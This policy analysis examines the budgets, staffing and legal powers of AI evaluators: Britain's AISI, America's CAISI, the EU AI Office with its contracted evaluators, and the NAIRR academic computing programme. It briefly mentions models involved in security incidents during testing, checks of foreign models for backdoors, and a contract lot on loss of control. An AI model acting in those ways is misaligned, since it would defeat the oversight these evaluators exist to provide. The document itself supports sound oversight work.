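AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Its access goes back to a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. That was a political promise, and AISI has since had to negotiate access with each company. DSIT reported in July 2026 that the institute had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI also does joint research with Google DeepMind under a separate memorandum of understanding. Such memoranda normally record intentions and aren't enforceable in court.

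The agreements have given AISI early access to some of the most powerful models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. In June 2026, a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" able to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of Parliament. Developers can also benefit from cooperating. AISI works with Britain's national security community, as Narayan noted in another answer on Parallel Parliament, so it can offer them expertise on attacks and weapons that few private evaluators could match.

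AISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With enough money, AISI could continue testing open-weight models even if every developer ended its agreement with the institute.

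By DSIT's count, AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, or about one a month if that covers November 2023 to March 2026. AISI has also published a Frontier AI Trends Report on what models can do in areas such as cyber security, chemistry and biology, and a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. Its free testing software, Inspect, lets academics and small nonprofits run evaluations without first building the tools. These are substantial results for an organisation of its size, though the number of models is little guide to how thoroughly AISI tested each one.

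Public funding removes the need to please a paying client, but it puts AISI inside a department, DSIT, that wants a good relationship with AI companies. DSIT tries to attract AI investment to Britain, and in June 2025 it announced a partnership with Google Cloud to modernise government computer systems. Under the October 2026 package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on detecting biological threats. The government is putting in £100 million. Although the lab is separate from AISI, ministers would now have more to lose if they upset the companies by publishing a damaging AISI report.

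Some politicians want AISI's work to depend less on voluntary commitments. In a Commons exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether relying on such commitments through AISI was insufficient, given warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. The minister pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Rules on use don't address the MP's concern, because they apply after a developer has released a model, while AISI's most valuable work comes before release. In October, Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. A legal duty to provide models would protect AISI's access, but developers, who now sometimes volunteer special versions and staff time, might then give it only what the law required.

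### Whether the budget keeps up

In a July 2026 research briefing, the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that lower-budget tests could lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. AISI was writing about the computing budget for a test, not its own funding. But the argument also applies to an institute with a flat budget, which would have to test fewer models, run shorter tests or cut something else as the tests became more demanding.

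Cheaper AI offsets part of this. On AISI's December cyber range, the median successful run cost 61% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. But this doesn't make new ranges cheaper to build. If AISI has to replace its hardest tests every few months, the main pressure on its budget will be the cost of engineers and contractors, and AISI struggles to hire staff at civil service pay rates. AI coding tools may eventually make new tests quicker to build, but someone will still have to check that each test measures what it should.

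Developers' spending is growing much faster than AISI's budget would have under the flat plan. At the same exchange rate, £60 million a year is about $80 million, and Anthropic's expected investment alongside Accenture averages two and a half times that. Even a budget of £100 million would leave AISI well behind. AISI doesn't have to match the companies' spending, because it can concentrate on the most dangerous capabilities and use the access they give it, but it needs enough skilled people to notice when a developer's own tests are too weak.

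Ministers presented the £120 million as a way to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks. They announced it after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, so it may reflect public alarm as much as a calculation of what AISI needs. Even so, an increase of this size is hard to reconcile with the view, only a year earlier, that maintaining current operations would be enough.

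## The budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Congress decides the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) every year, whereas Britain planned AISI's budget four years ahead. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and told it to focus more on national security and foreign AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most documents about its funding predate that change and call it CAISI.

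### Three figures for fiscal 2026

NIST's money comes from the annual appropriations act for Commerce, Justice and science agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) explains. An appropriation gives an agency money it can spend. Congress gives NIST large sums for broad purposes and uses an explanatory statement accompanying the act to tell the agency how to divide them.

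The appropriations act for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) gave NIST $1.85 billion. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the accompanying statement, which sets aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement across NIST and "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still follow the instruction.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years. In a letter to Congress co-signed by 25 other organisations, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) treated the $10 million as part of the $55 million, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. On that reading, at least $45 million went to AI work elsewhere in NIST.

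The third figure, $15 million, comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants Congress to give CAISI more money. It is the sum of the $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan for fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The $15 million is therefore a better guide than the appropriation alone to what CAISI could spend in 2026. If Congress repeated the same appropriation in fiscal 2027, after the loan period, CAISI's budget would fall by a third.

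### What CAISI is supposed to do

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that CAISI develop and run evaluations for national security risks, check foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), and track how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. CAISI also helps write standards, advises other agencies and represents the United States in international discussions. The plan doesn't legally require these tasks, so CAISI can drop some if it runs out of money.

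The Institute for Progress estimated what the whole list would cost. It interviewed members of leading evaluation organisations, compared its staffing assumptions with those of AISI and other groups, and put a price on four kinds of work:

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---:|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
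| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Sum | $52.0 million |

Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million. The method starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard civil service scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. This gives about $350,000 per employee. The estimate then adds 10% for other overhead, and to that sum another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing:

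total = staff cost × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08)

Working backwards from $84 million gives a staff cost of about $65 million, enough for 185 people. Computing comes to $5.7 million.

### Testing the $84 million estimate

The published parts don't quite add up to $84 million. The $52 million would pay for about 149 specialists, leaving room for 36 support staff, or one for every four specialists. But the Institute for Progress describes one for every six to ten, which would bring the total down to between $74 million and $79 million. The institute also calls its figure "at least" $84 million in the summary and "up to" $84 million in the appendix, which fits the calculation better.

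The estimate may also double-count some overhead. The multiplier of 1.8 comes from NIST's own ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, so it probably already includes some of what the extra 10% is meant to cover. Removing that 10% would lower the estimate to about $76 million.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. METR's lowest advertised salary for evaluation staff, $286,000, is 47% above the salary used in the model. If CAISI paid all its staff that much, the same method would give a total of about $123 million. CAISI wouldn't need to pay everybody so well, but it competes with METR and the developers for its most skilled people. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that its flat rate understates the cost of senior technical staff and overstates the cost of administrators.

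The least convincing assumption is that evaluations "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would let CAISI build its tests early and then move the engineers to other work. A model beat AISI's hardest cyber range the first time the institute used it. Some tests, such as a check for a known kind of backdoor, will last, but a centre that measures the most advanced models will have to keep building harder tests. The $24.6 million for development therefore looks like a permanent cost.

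The $5.7 million computing budget is hard to judge without knowing whether developers will charge for tokens. It could be ample if they waive the charges but too little otherwise. At list price, it would buy about half the tokens a thief could have used in a year with the single API key stolen from METR.

These errors partly cancel out, and $75 million to $125 million seems a reasonable range for the full list of tasks. Evaluation alone would cost less. Developing and running evaluations, together with the standards work that the estimate doesn't separate from them, accounts for $38.3 million of the $52 million. Adding a proportional share of the other costs brings that to about $62 million.

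The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. This comparison is a poor argument for more money, because testing a model costs about the same however large the government is.

A smaller version of CAISI would cost $26 million. It could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, but would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or industry. The table shows how many people CAISI could support at different budgets under the think tank's method.

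| Annual amount | What it is | Staff |
|---:|---|---:|
| $10 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation (maximum) | 22 |
| $20 million | Amount in Obernolte's bill | 44 |
| $26 million | Estimate for a limited CAISI | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | 185 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 220 |

AISI already has more than 100 technical staff.

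### Authorisations and the fiscal 2027 budget

Two of the amounts in the table are authorisations, which would not give CAISI any money by themselves. An authorisation is a law that permits Congress to fund a programme, often up to a stated sum, but the programme gets nothing until Congress also passes an appropriation. If Congress authorised $100 million and appropriated $10 million, CAISI would have $10 million to spend.

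The main authorisation bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor is Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House science committee advanced it in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. According to FedScoop, the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the amendment. At a hearing in July, Obernolte still thought the right figure would be close to $100 million. The draft Great American AI Act also contains $100 million a year, for fiscal 2027 to 2029.

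The bill would help CAISI even without new money, because a statute would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to close it or give it a completely different job. No law currently defines what CAISI does, which makes it much easier to change, and it has had two new names and a new mandate since June 2025.

Congress has not finished appropriations for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The president requested $27 million for CAISI: an $11 million base plus $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The Institute for Progress points out that the administration prepared this request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than earlier models.

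The same request would shrink the rest of NIST's research. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, implies that the president asked for $729 million for NIST's research programmes, excluding local projects, compared with $844 million in fiscal 2026. CAISI's budget would more than double while total funding for the programmes fell 14%. The increase would in effect come out of NIST's other research, which includes measurement research that good evaluations need.

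In May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve its bill, which would give NIST a total of $1.3 billion, 29.6% less than in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 12 November, and its Republican members' summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST. Neither committee's summary gives an amount for CAISI.

The government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies at their existing funding levels, which expires on 11 December 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress will most likely pass another one lasting until February or March. The White House has reportedly suggested 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. Under that date, CAISI would have received about $5 million for six months, and its planned expansion would have to wait unless Congress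 made an exception.

A late appropriation is hard to use well. If Congress approved the full $27 million at the end of March, CAISI would have about $22 million to spend in the remaining six months, more than twice its usual annual budget. It could buy computing and sign contracts, but it couldn't hire and train dozens of specialists that quickly.

### Money from outside the annual appropriation

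The Institute for Progress suggests that one way to fund CAISI if Congress doesn't act is for NIST's leaders to move money from other research, since they have considerable discretion over about 70% of a $1.1 billion account. However, according to Federal Budget IQ, the fiscal 2026 act bars agencies from cutting or redirecting money from any programme listed in the accompanying report without the appropriations committees' approval. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would also take nearly a tenth of the flexible money.

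The Commerce Department has a separate fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, for one-off expenses. It could pay for secure computers or a new set of tests, but it is a bad way to pay salaries. Other federal agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff. Taxpayers would still bear the cost, though the agency that paid would have more say over what CAISI tested.

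The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation to accept money from companies and philanthropies for NIST's work. The Institute for Progress thinks this money should supplement appropriations by funding fellowships and joint projects, while appropriations continue to pay for CAISI's core work. That limit is important because using developers' money for evaluations would recreate the conflict of interest that public funding is supposed to avoid. The bill would be safer if it barred frontier developers from supporting anyone who tests their models.

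### Models by voluntary agreement

CAISI, like the UK's AISI, relies on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after their release. It used this access to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI. In 2025 CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can use a web browser, and OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI benefited directly from this testing, which helps explain why companies cooperate.

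CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. In September 2025 it evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were behind American models in performance and security. CAISI's mandate includes studying foreign AI, but the US government also has an interest in this result because it wants American companies to win. Publishing the methods in detail lets other researchers check the result.

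CAISI has since stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News. Some results should stay secret, such as a working method for breaking into a power grid. But if CAISI publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether it tested a model at all, and other evaluators can't learn from work that taxpayers funded.

Some parts of the government may also lack access to new models. The Institute for Progress reports that the agency that defends critical infrastructure against hackers still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. More money for CAISI wouldn't guarantee other agencies access, but a larger staff could at least brief them on what a new model can do.

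### Whether the federal role should grow

The strongest reason to expand CAISI is that some evaluations need information only the government has. Testing whether a model helps build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge, and assessing foreign AI may draw on intelligence reports. Private evaluators can't easily do this work, and a developer has little reason to pay for all of it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", mainly because the government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more elsewhere.

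The case is weaker for general tests of what models can do. The Institute for Progress assigns few staff to these tests because it thinks industry already does them well. It also accepts that outsiders could do much of the research on backdoors. CAISI would still be useful as a check on developers' own results, but it doesn't need to repeat every coding benchmark in a system card.

Many of those asking for more money have an interest in the outcome. FAR.AI, which signed the April letter, could win contracts from a better-funded CAISI. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may want better testing, but a company can also prefer a friendly federal tester that relies on voluntary access over a regulator with legal powers. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration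 hasn't explained how it will check that they comply.

CAISI's management is a more serious reason for caution. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head is now also CAISI's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

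If the White House takes an interest in CAISI, it may well get the center a larger budget, and would then find it easier to influence what the center publishes. Public money doesn't protect an evaluator from the influence of an administration that has promised to keep American AI companies ahead.

The $27 million request is easy to justify despite these problems, because CAISI's current appropriation pays for only about 22 people. An immediate increase to $100 million would be harder to defend while CAISI has no permanent director and publishes nothing. Congress could raise the budget in stages and require CAISI to publish at least a short summary of each evaluation, including who supplied the model and on what terms.

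## The European AI Office and the EU rules on outside evaluators

AISI and CAISI can test unreleased models only if the developers agree. The European AI Office can order a developer to give it access to a model, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The office is part of the digital policy department of the Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

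### Staff and money

The office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Two other counts are slightly lower: *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gave 38. All three counts are well under half of AISI's technical staff, but above the roughly 22 people that CAISI's $10 million appropriation would support.

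The office's workload is growing too. Amendments that took effect on 27 July gave it sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. The Commission plans about 40 new contract posts in two of the office's units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team of 36 to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026)). New posts will help only if the office can fill them, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the office's staff had moved to AISI that year.

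Transformer puts the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million ($55 million), citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Transformer compares this with AISI's initial £100 million, so the figure is probably start-up money, not an annual budget. The money also covers the office's other work, such as promoting socially useful AI.

Some evaluation money comes from elsewhere in the EU budget. The office's largest known set of evaluation contracts draws on the Digital Europe Programme, a fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, also studies how to evaluate models and published six reports on general-purpose AI in October 2025 (MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025)). Calculating total EU spending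 on evaluation would require separating out the relevant part of each of these budgets.

Canada's 2024 federal budget gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the £60 million a year that Britain originally planned for AISI.

### The technical-assistance contracts

In 2025 the Commission invited outside organisations to bid for work on AI safety. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the expected value as €9.08 million. By the final call in July, the estimate had risen to €9.33 million (licitatia.ro's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025)). The Commission divided the work into six lots. The values below are early estimates from the LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, not the prices the winners agreed. The table lists contractors that announced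 their role or that The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) identified from procurement records.

| Lot | Subject | Estimated value | Contractors |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8m | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.0m | – |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8m | METR, EquiStamp, Epoch AI |
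| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Lots 4 to 6: €3.48m | FAR.AI (subcontractor) |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | | Technopolis Group |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | | – |

Besides running tests, contractors on the first five lots hold workshops on how a disaster might happen, propose risk thresholds, write a standard reporting template and brief officials on new models, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. They also build new tests and provide red-teaming or uplift studies on demand. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model's help.

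The Commission will keep the new tests private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them, a risk that became widely known through the FrontierMath dispute. But other evaluators can't reuse private tests or check whether they measure what they should, so the Commission will need someone outside the contract to review them.

The budgets are small for this much work. FAR.AI's contract lasts three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). If it is worth the estimated €1.8 million, that is €600,000 a year, or about $710,000 at Transformer's exchange rate. This would pay for three researchers at the rate used in TasteVal, and six organisations have to share it. If all the lots last three years, the whole tender comes to about €3.1 million a year.

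In late 2025 the Commission awarded METR its contract for the lot on loss of control, which the EU's Code of Practice describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI divided the estimated €1.8 million equally, METR would get €600,000 in all, about 1% of the commitments it raised from donors in six months of 2026. A sum this small gives METR little financial reason to please the Commission, but it also means that the donors who funded METR's expertise are in effect subsidising the EU.

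The Commission is buying from a small number of evaluators. FAR.AI and EquiStamp each work on two lots. SecureBio (2026) already had a contract with CAISI for biological evaluations, so American and European officials may rely on the same few specialists. Sharing specialists saves money, since a group that has built one biological test can build the next more cheaply. But if both governments get the same result from the same contractor, one result doesn't independently confirm the other.

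### The power to evaluate a model

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. *Article 92*, published on the European Commission's website, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. It can check whether a developer has complied with the Act if the information it has already requested isn't enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a formal alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

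The office may begin with a structured dialogue with the developer about its own tests and safeguards. If the office then demands access, it must state its legal basis and reasons, set a deadline, and warn the developer about fines. According to Stan, these can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual sales.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, lets the European Commission demand a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a developer cannot grant access but keep the rate limit too low for a large test. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's activity, a power that other evaluators lack.

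The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It can choose experts through an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire a contractor under the EU's procurement rules. Before appointing anyone, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider any earlier appointments it gave the expert, which is a sensible precaution because evaluators could come to depend on government work.

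None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. If the Commission wanted METR to evaluate an OpenAI model in early 2027, for example, it would have to weigh METR's June 2026 non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI but could still make the appointment. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier models. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

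The office started cautiously. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). This caution may be wise for a unit of about 40 people, and the law makes information requests the natural first step in checking compliance. But by October the Commission had received criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

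### Who would pay for a compulsory evaluation

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation includes a rule on costs. The Commission would presumably pay its own staff and any experts it appoints, because neither text lets it charge the developer. The developer must provide access, so it would pay for its employees' time and any special version of the model. It is less certain who would pay for tokens. A developer could argue that a duty to give access isn't a duty to give away computing, while the Commission could reply that the regulation forbids constraints that impede the evaluation, and that a large bill is one. The Commission has the better argument, but it would be easier to settle the point in writing before the first dispute.

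If the developer does supply the tokens, its share of the cost in the invented ledger would stay the same, and taxpayers would replace the donors. But the developer could not withdraw its share after a critical report, so compulsory access removes much of the leverage that comes with free tokens. It does not pay for the engineers who would use those tokens.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

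Most outside evaluations will probably result from a different set of rules, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk. With two exemptions, signatories must have independent external evaluators test such a model before its release, as well as testing it themselves.

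The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed or on the market before the Code. The developer must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and must not differ in any known way that would make it more dangerous. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify, but a new flagship that is much better at hacking couldn't qualify on cyber risk.

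The second exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The developer must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some exemption is necessary while experts are scarce. But the chapter sets no minimum fee or standard contract terms, so a developer that offered little money and demanded control over publication might attract nobody. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the search had been sincere.

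Evaluators also have to be independent, which the chapter defines as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaching conclusions free of its control. The definition doesn't ban fees or set a threshold for dependence. A firm that earned 2% of its income from a developer would probably pass, while one that earned 60% should not. Accenture would be a difficult case, because its conflict of interest comes mainly from selling Claude services, not from depending on Anthropic's fee. The chapter's requirement for suitable conflict-of-interest policies would have to cover that conflict.

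For tests before release, the developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, including computing. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. By comparison, AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. The duty to provide resources could cover most of the cost of using the model, but the chapter doesn't specify who pays the evaluators' salaries. A developer could pay the evaluators a fee, or a nonprofit could cover their salaries with donations.

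### Free access after release

The chapter is more explicit about models already on the market. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. "Free" most naturally means free of charge, although the glossary doesn't define it. Signatories may provide the access through an API, on their own hardware or by releasing the weights. They don't have to provide it for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

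This goes well beyond OpenAI's standard research grants. It would also make free access less dependent on the developer's goodwill, which matters because an evaluator that relied heavily on one company's tokens might fail the chapter's test of independence. Developers must publish their selection criteria, but they still choose who gets access and decide how many evaluators and tokens are adequate. One company could decide that three evaluators with a modest allowance are enough, while another could support thirty.

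Signatories also promise not to train on evaluators' tests without permission and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. Evaluators lose that protection if, for example, they deliberately disrupt the service or endanger the public. A developer's disclosure procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts set no such limit, though they covered work OpenAI had commissioned, much of it before release.

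Small and medium-sized developers can ask the AI Office for support or resources to meet these duties, so taxpayers may pay part of the cost. Frontier developers would rarely need this help.

The Code could also make the costs easier to see. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that describes the access and other resources it gave external evaluators, or have the evaluators send those details themselves. The office should be collecting some of the information that Staufer and colleagues found missing from published evaluations. The public may see little of it, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The office could publish yearly totals of free tokens and testing time for each developer without revealing which evaluator received them.

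## Public computing resources for academic evaluation

University researchers can also test frontier models, but few have donors like METR's or access agreements like AISI's. To test an open-weight model, they need graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. A closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra runs only on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, so researchers have to pay for the tokens they use, even if their university owns GPUs.

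The two resources also support different research. A researcher with a model's weights can examine its internal activity, retrain it, and repeat the same test years later. A researcher with only an API key sees what the developer chooses to return, and loses access when the developer retires the model.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

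### The NAIRR pilot

The main American response is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. It began as a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners at launch, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. By 2026 NAIRR had 13 agencies besides NSF and 28 outside partners.

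NAIRR provides computing resources but does not fund projects. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants need other funding for the research itself, and requests have no fixed upper limit. Applicants must work in the United States, at a university, nonprofit, public agency or, in some cases, a small company.

Applicants submit a proposal of up to three pages, setting out the research and calculating the computing it needs. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds that take place about once a month. A committee then matches successful projects to computers or credits and can change the amount. Applicants hear within three months and wait another one to three weeks for an account (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). They have up to a year to use the award. A smaller start-up award, for up to three months on a single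 resource, takes about two weeks to approve.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) presents two requests as excellent examples for applicants to copy. One asks for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on a different type of AI chip. Four GPUs running non-stop would take 17 months to provide the 50,000 GPU-hours. The other asks for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens over a year, which is 16 times the maximum award from OpenAI's own research programme. The amounts requested give an idea of scale, but they may differ from average awards.

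Evaluation qualifies for the NAIRR pilot, whose example uses include benchmarking models for "capabilities, security, and trust". The 2024 call for proposals, reproduced in ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, had a focus area for research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy, but by September 2025 the closest focus area combined "interpretability, security and trust" with methods for scientific discovery.

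It is unclear how many projects concern safety or evaluation. The first 35 included work on language model safety, agricultural pests and aquatic science, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. NSF's anniversary summary and its September 2026 announcement give totals without a count by subject. NAIRR publishes each project's title, abstract and resources, so such a count is possible.

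### Money and status in 2026

GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but NSF is making it permanent. In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The award pays for coordination, a web portal, training and user support, so the GPUs and tokens have to come from elsewhere. The pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators so far, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026).

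The fiscal 2026 spending bill that the House passed included $30 million for NAIRR (MacKenzie, *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*). The enacted law gave NIST the same total as that bill, so the NAIRR money probably survived too. NSF also has a new $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

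NSF's own budget is a bigger worry. For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress to cut it by 55%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NSF estimates it would then fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. NAIRR users must bring their own research funding, so such a cut would leave fewer academics able to use the computers even if NAIRR itself lost no funding.

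In the first round, reviewers approved 50 projects, but NAIRR had room for only 35. Access may also be uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the most research-intensive American universities had about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Those figures predate NAIRR, which admits institutions of any size, but a small college may have nobody who can write the application or set up the software.

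### How much comes from companies

NSF lists what each partner promised during the pilot. Seven of the pledges have a dollar value:

| Partner | Pledge | What it consists of |
|---|---:|---|
| NVIDIA | $30.0 million | $24 million of cloud computing, plus software and training |
| Microsoft | $20.0 million | Cloud credits, with access to models including OpenAI's |
| Datavant | $2.6 million | Tools and staff for linking private health data |
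| Vocareum | $2.4 million | Online notebooks and cloud resources for students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million | Model credits and ChatGPT accounts |
| Omidyar Network | $0.5 million | Computing, staff time and expertise |
| OpenMined | Up to $0.5 million | Cloud credits for work on sensitive data |
| Sum | $57.25 million | |

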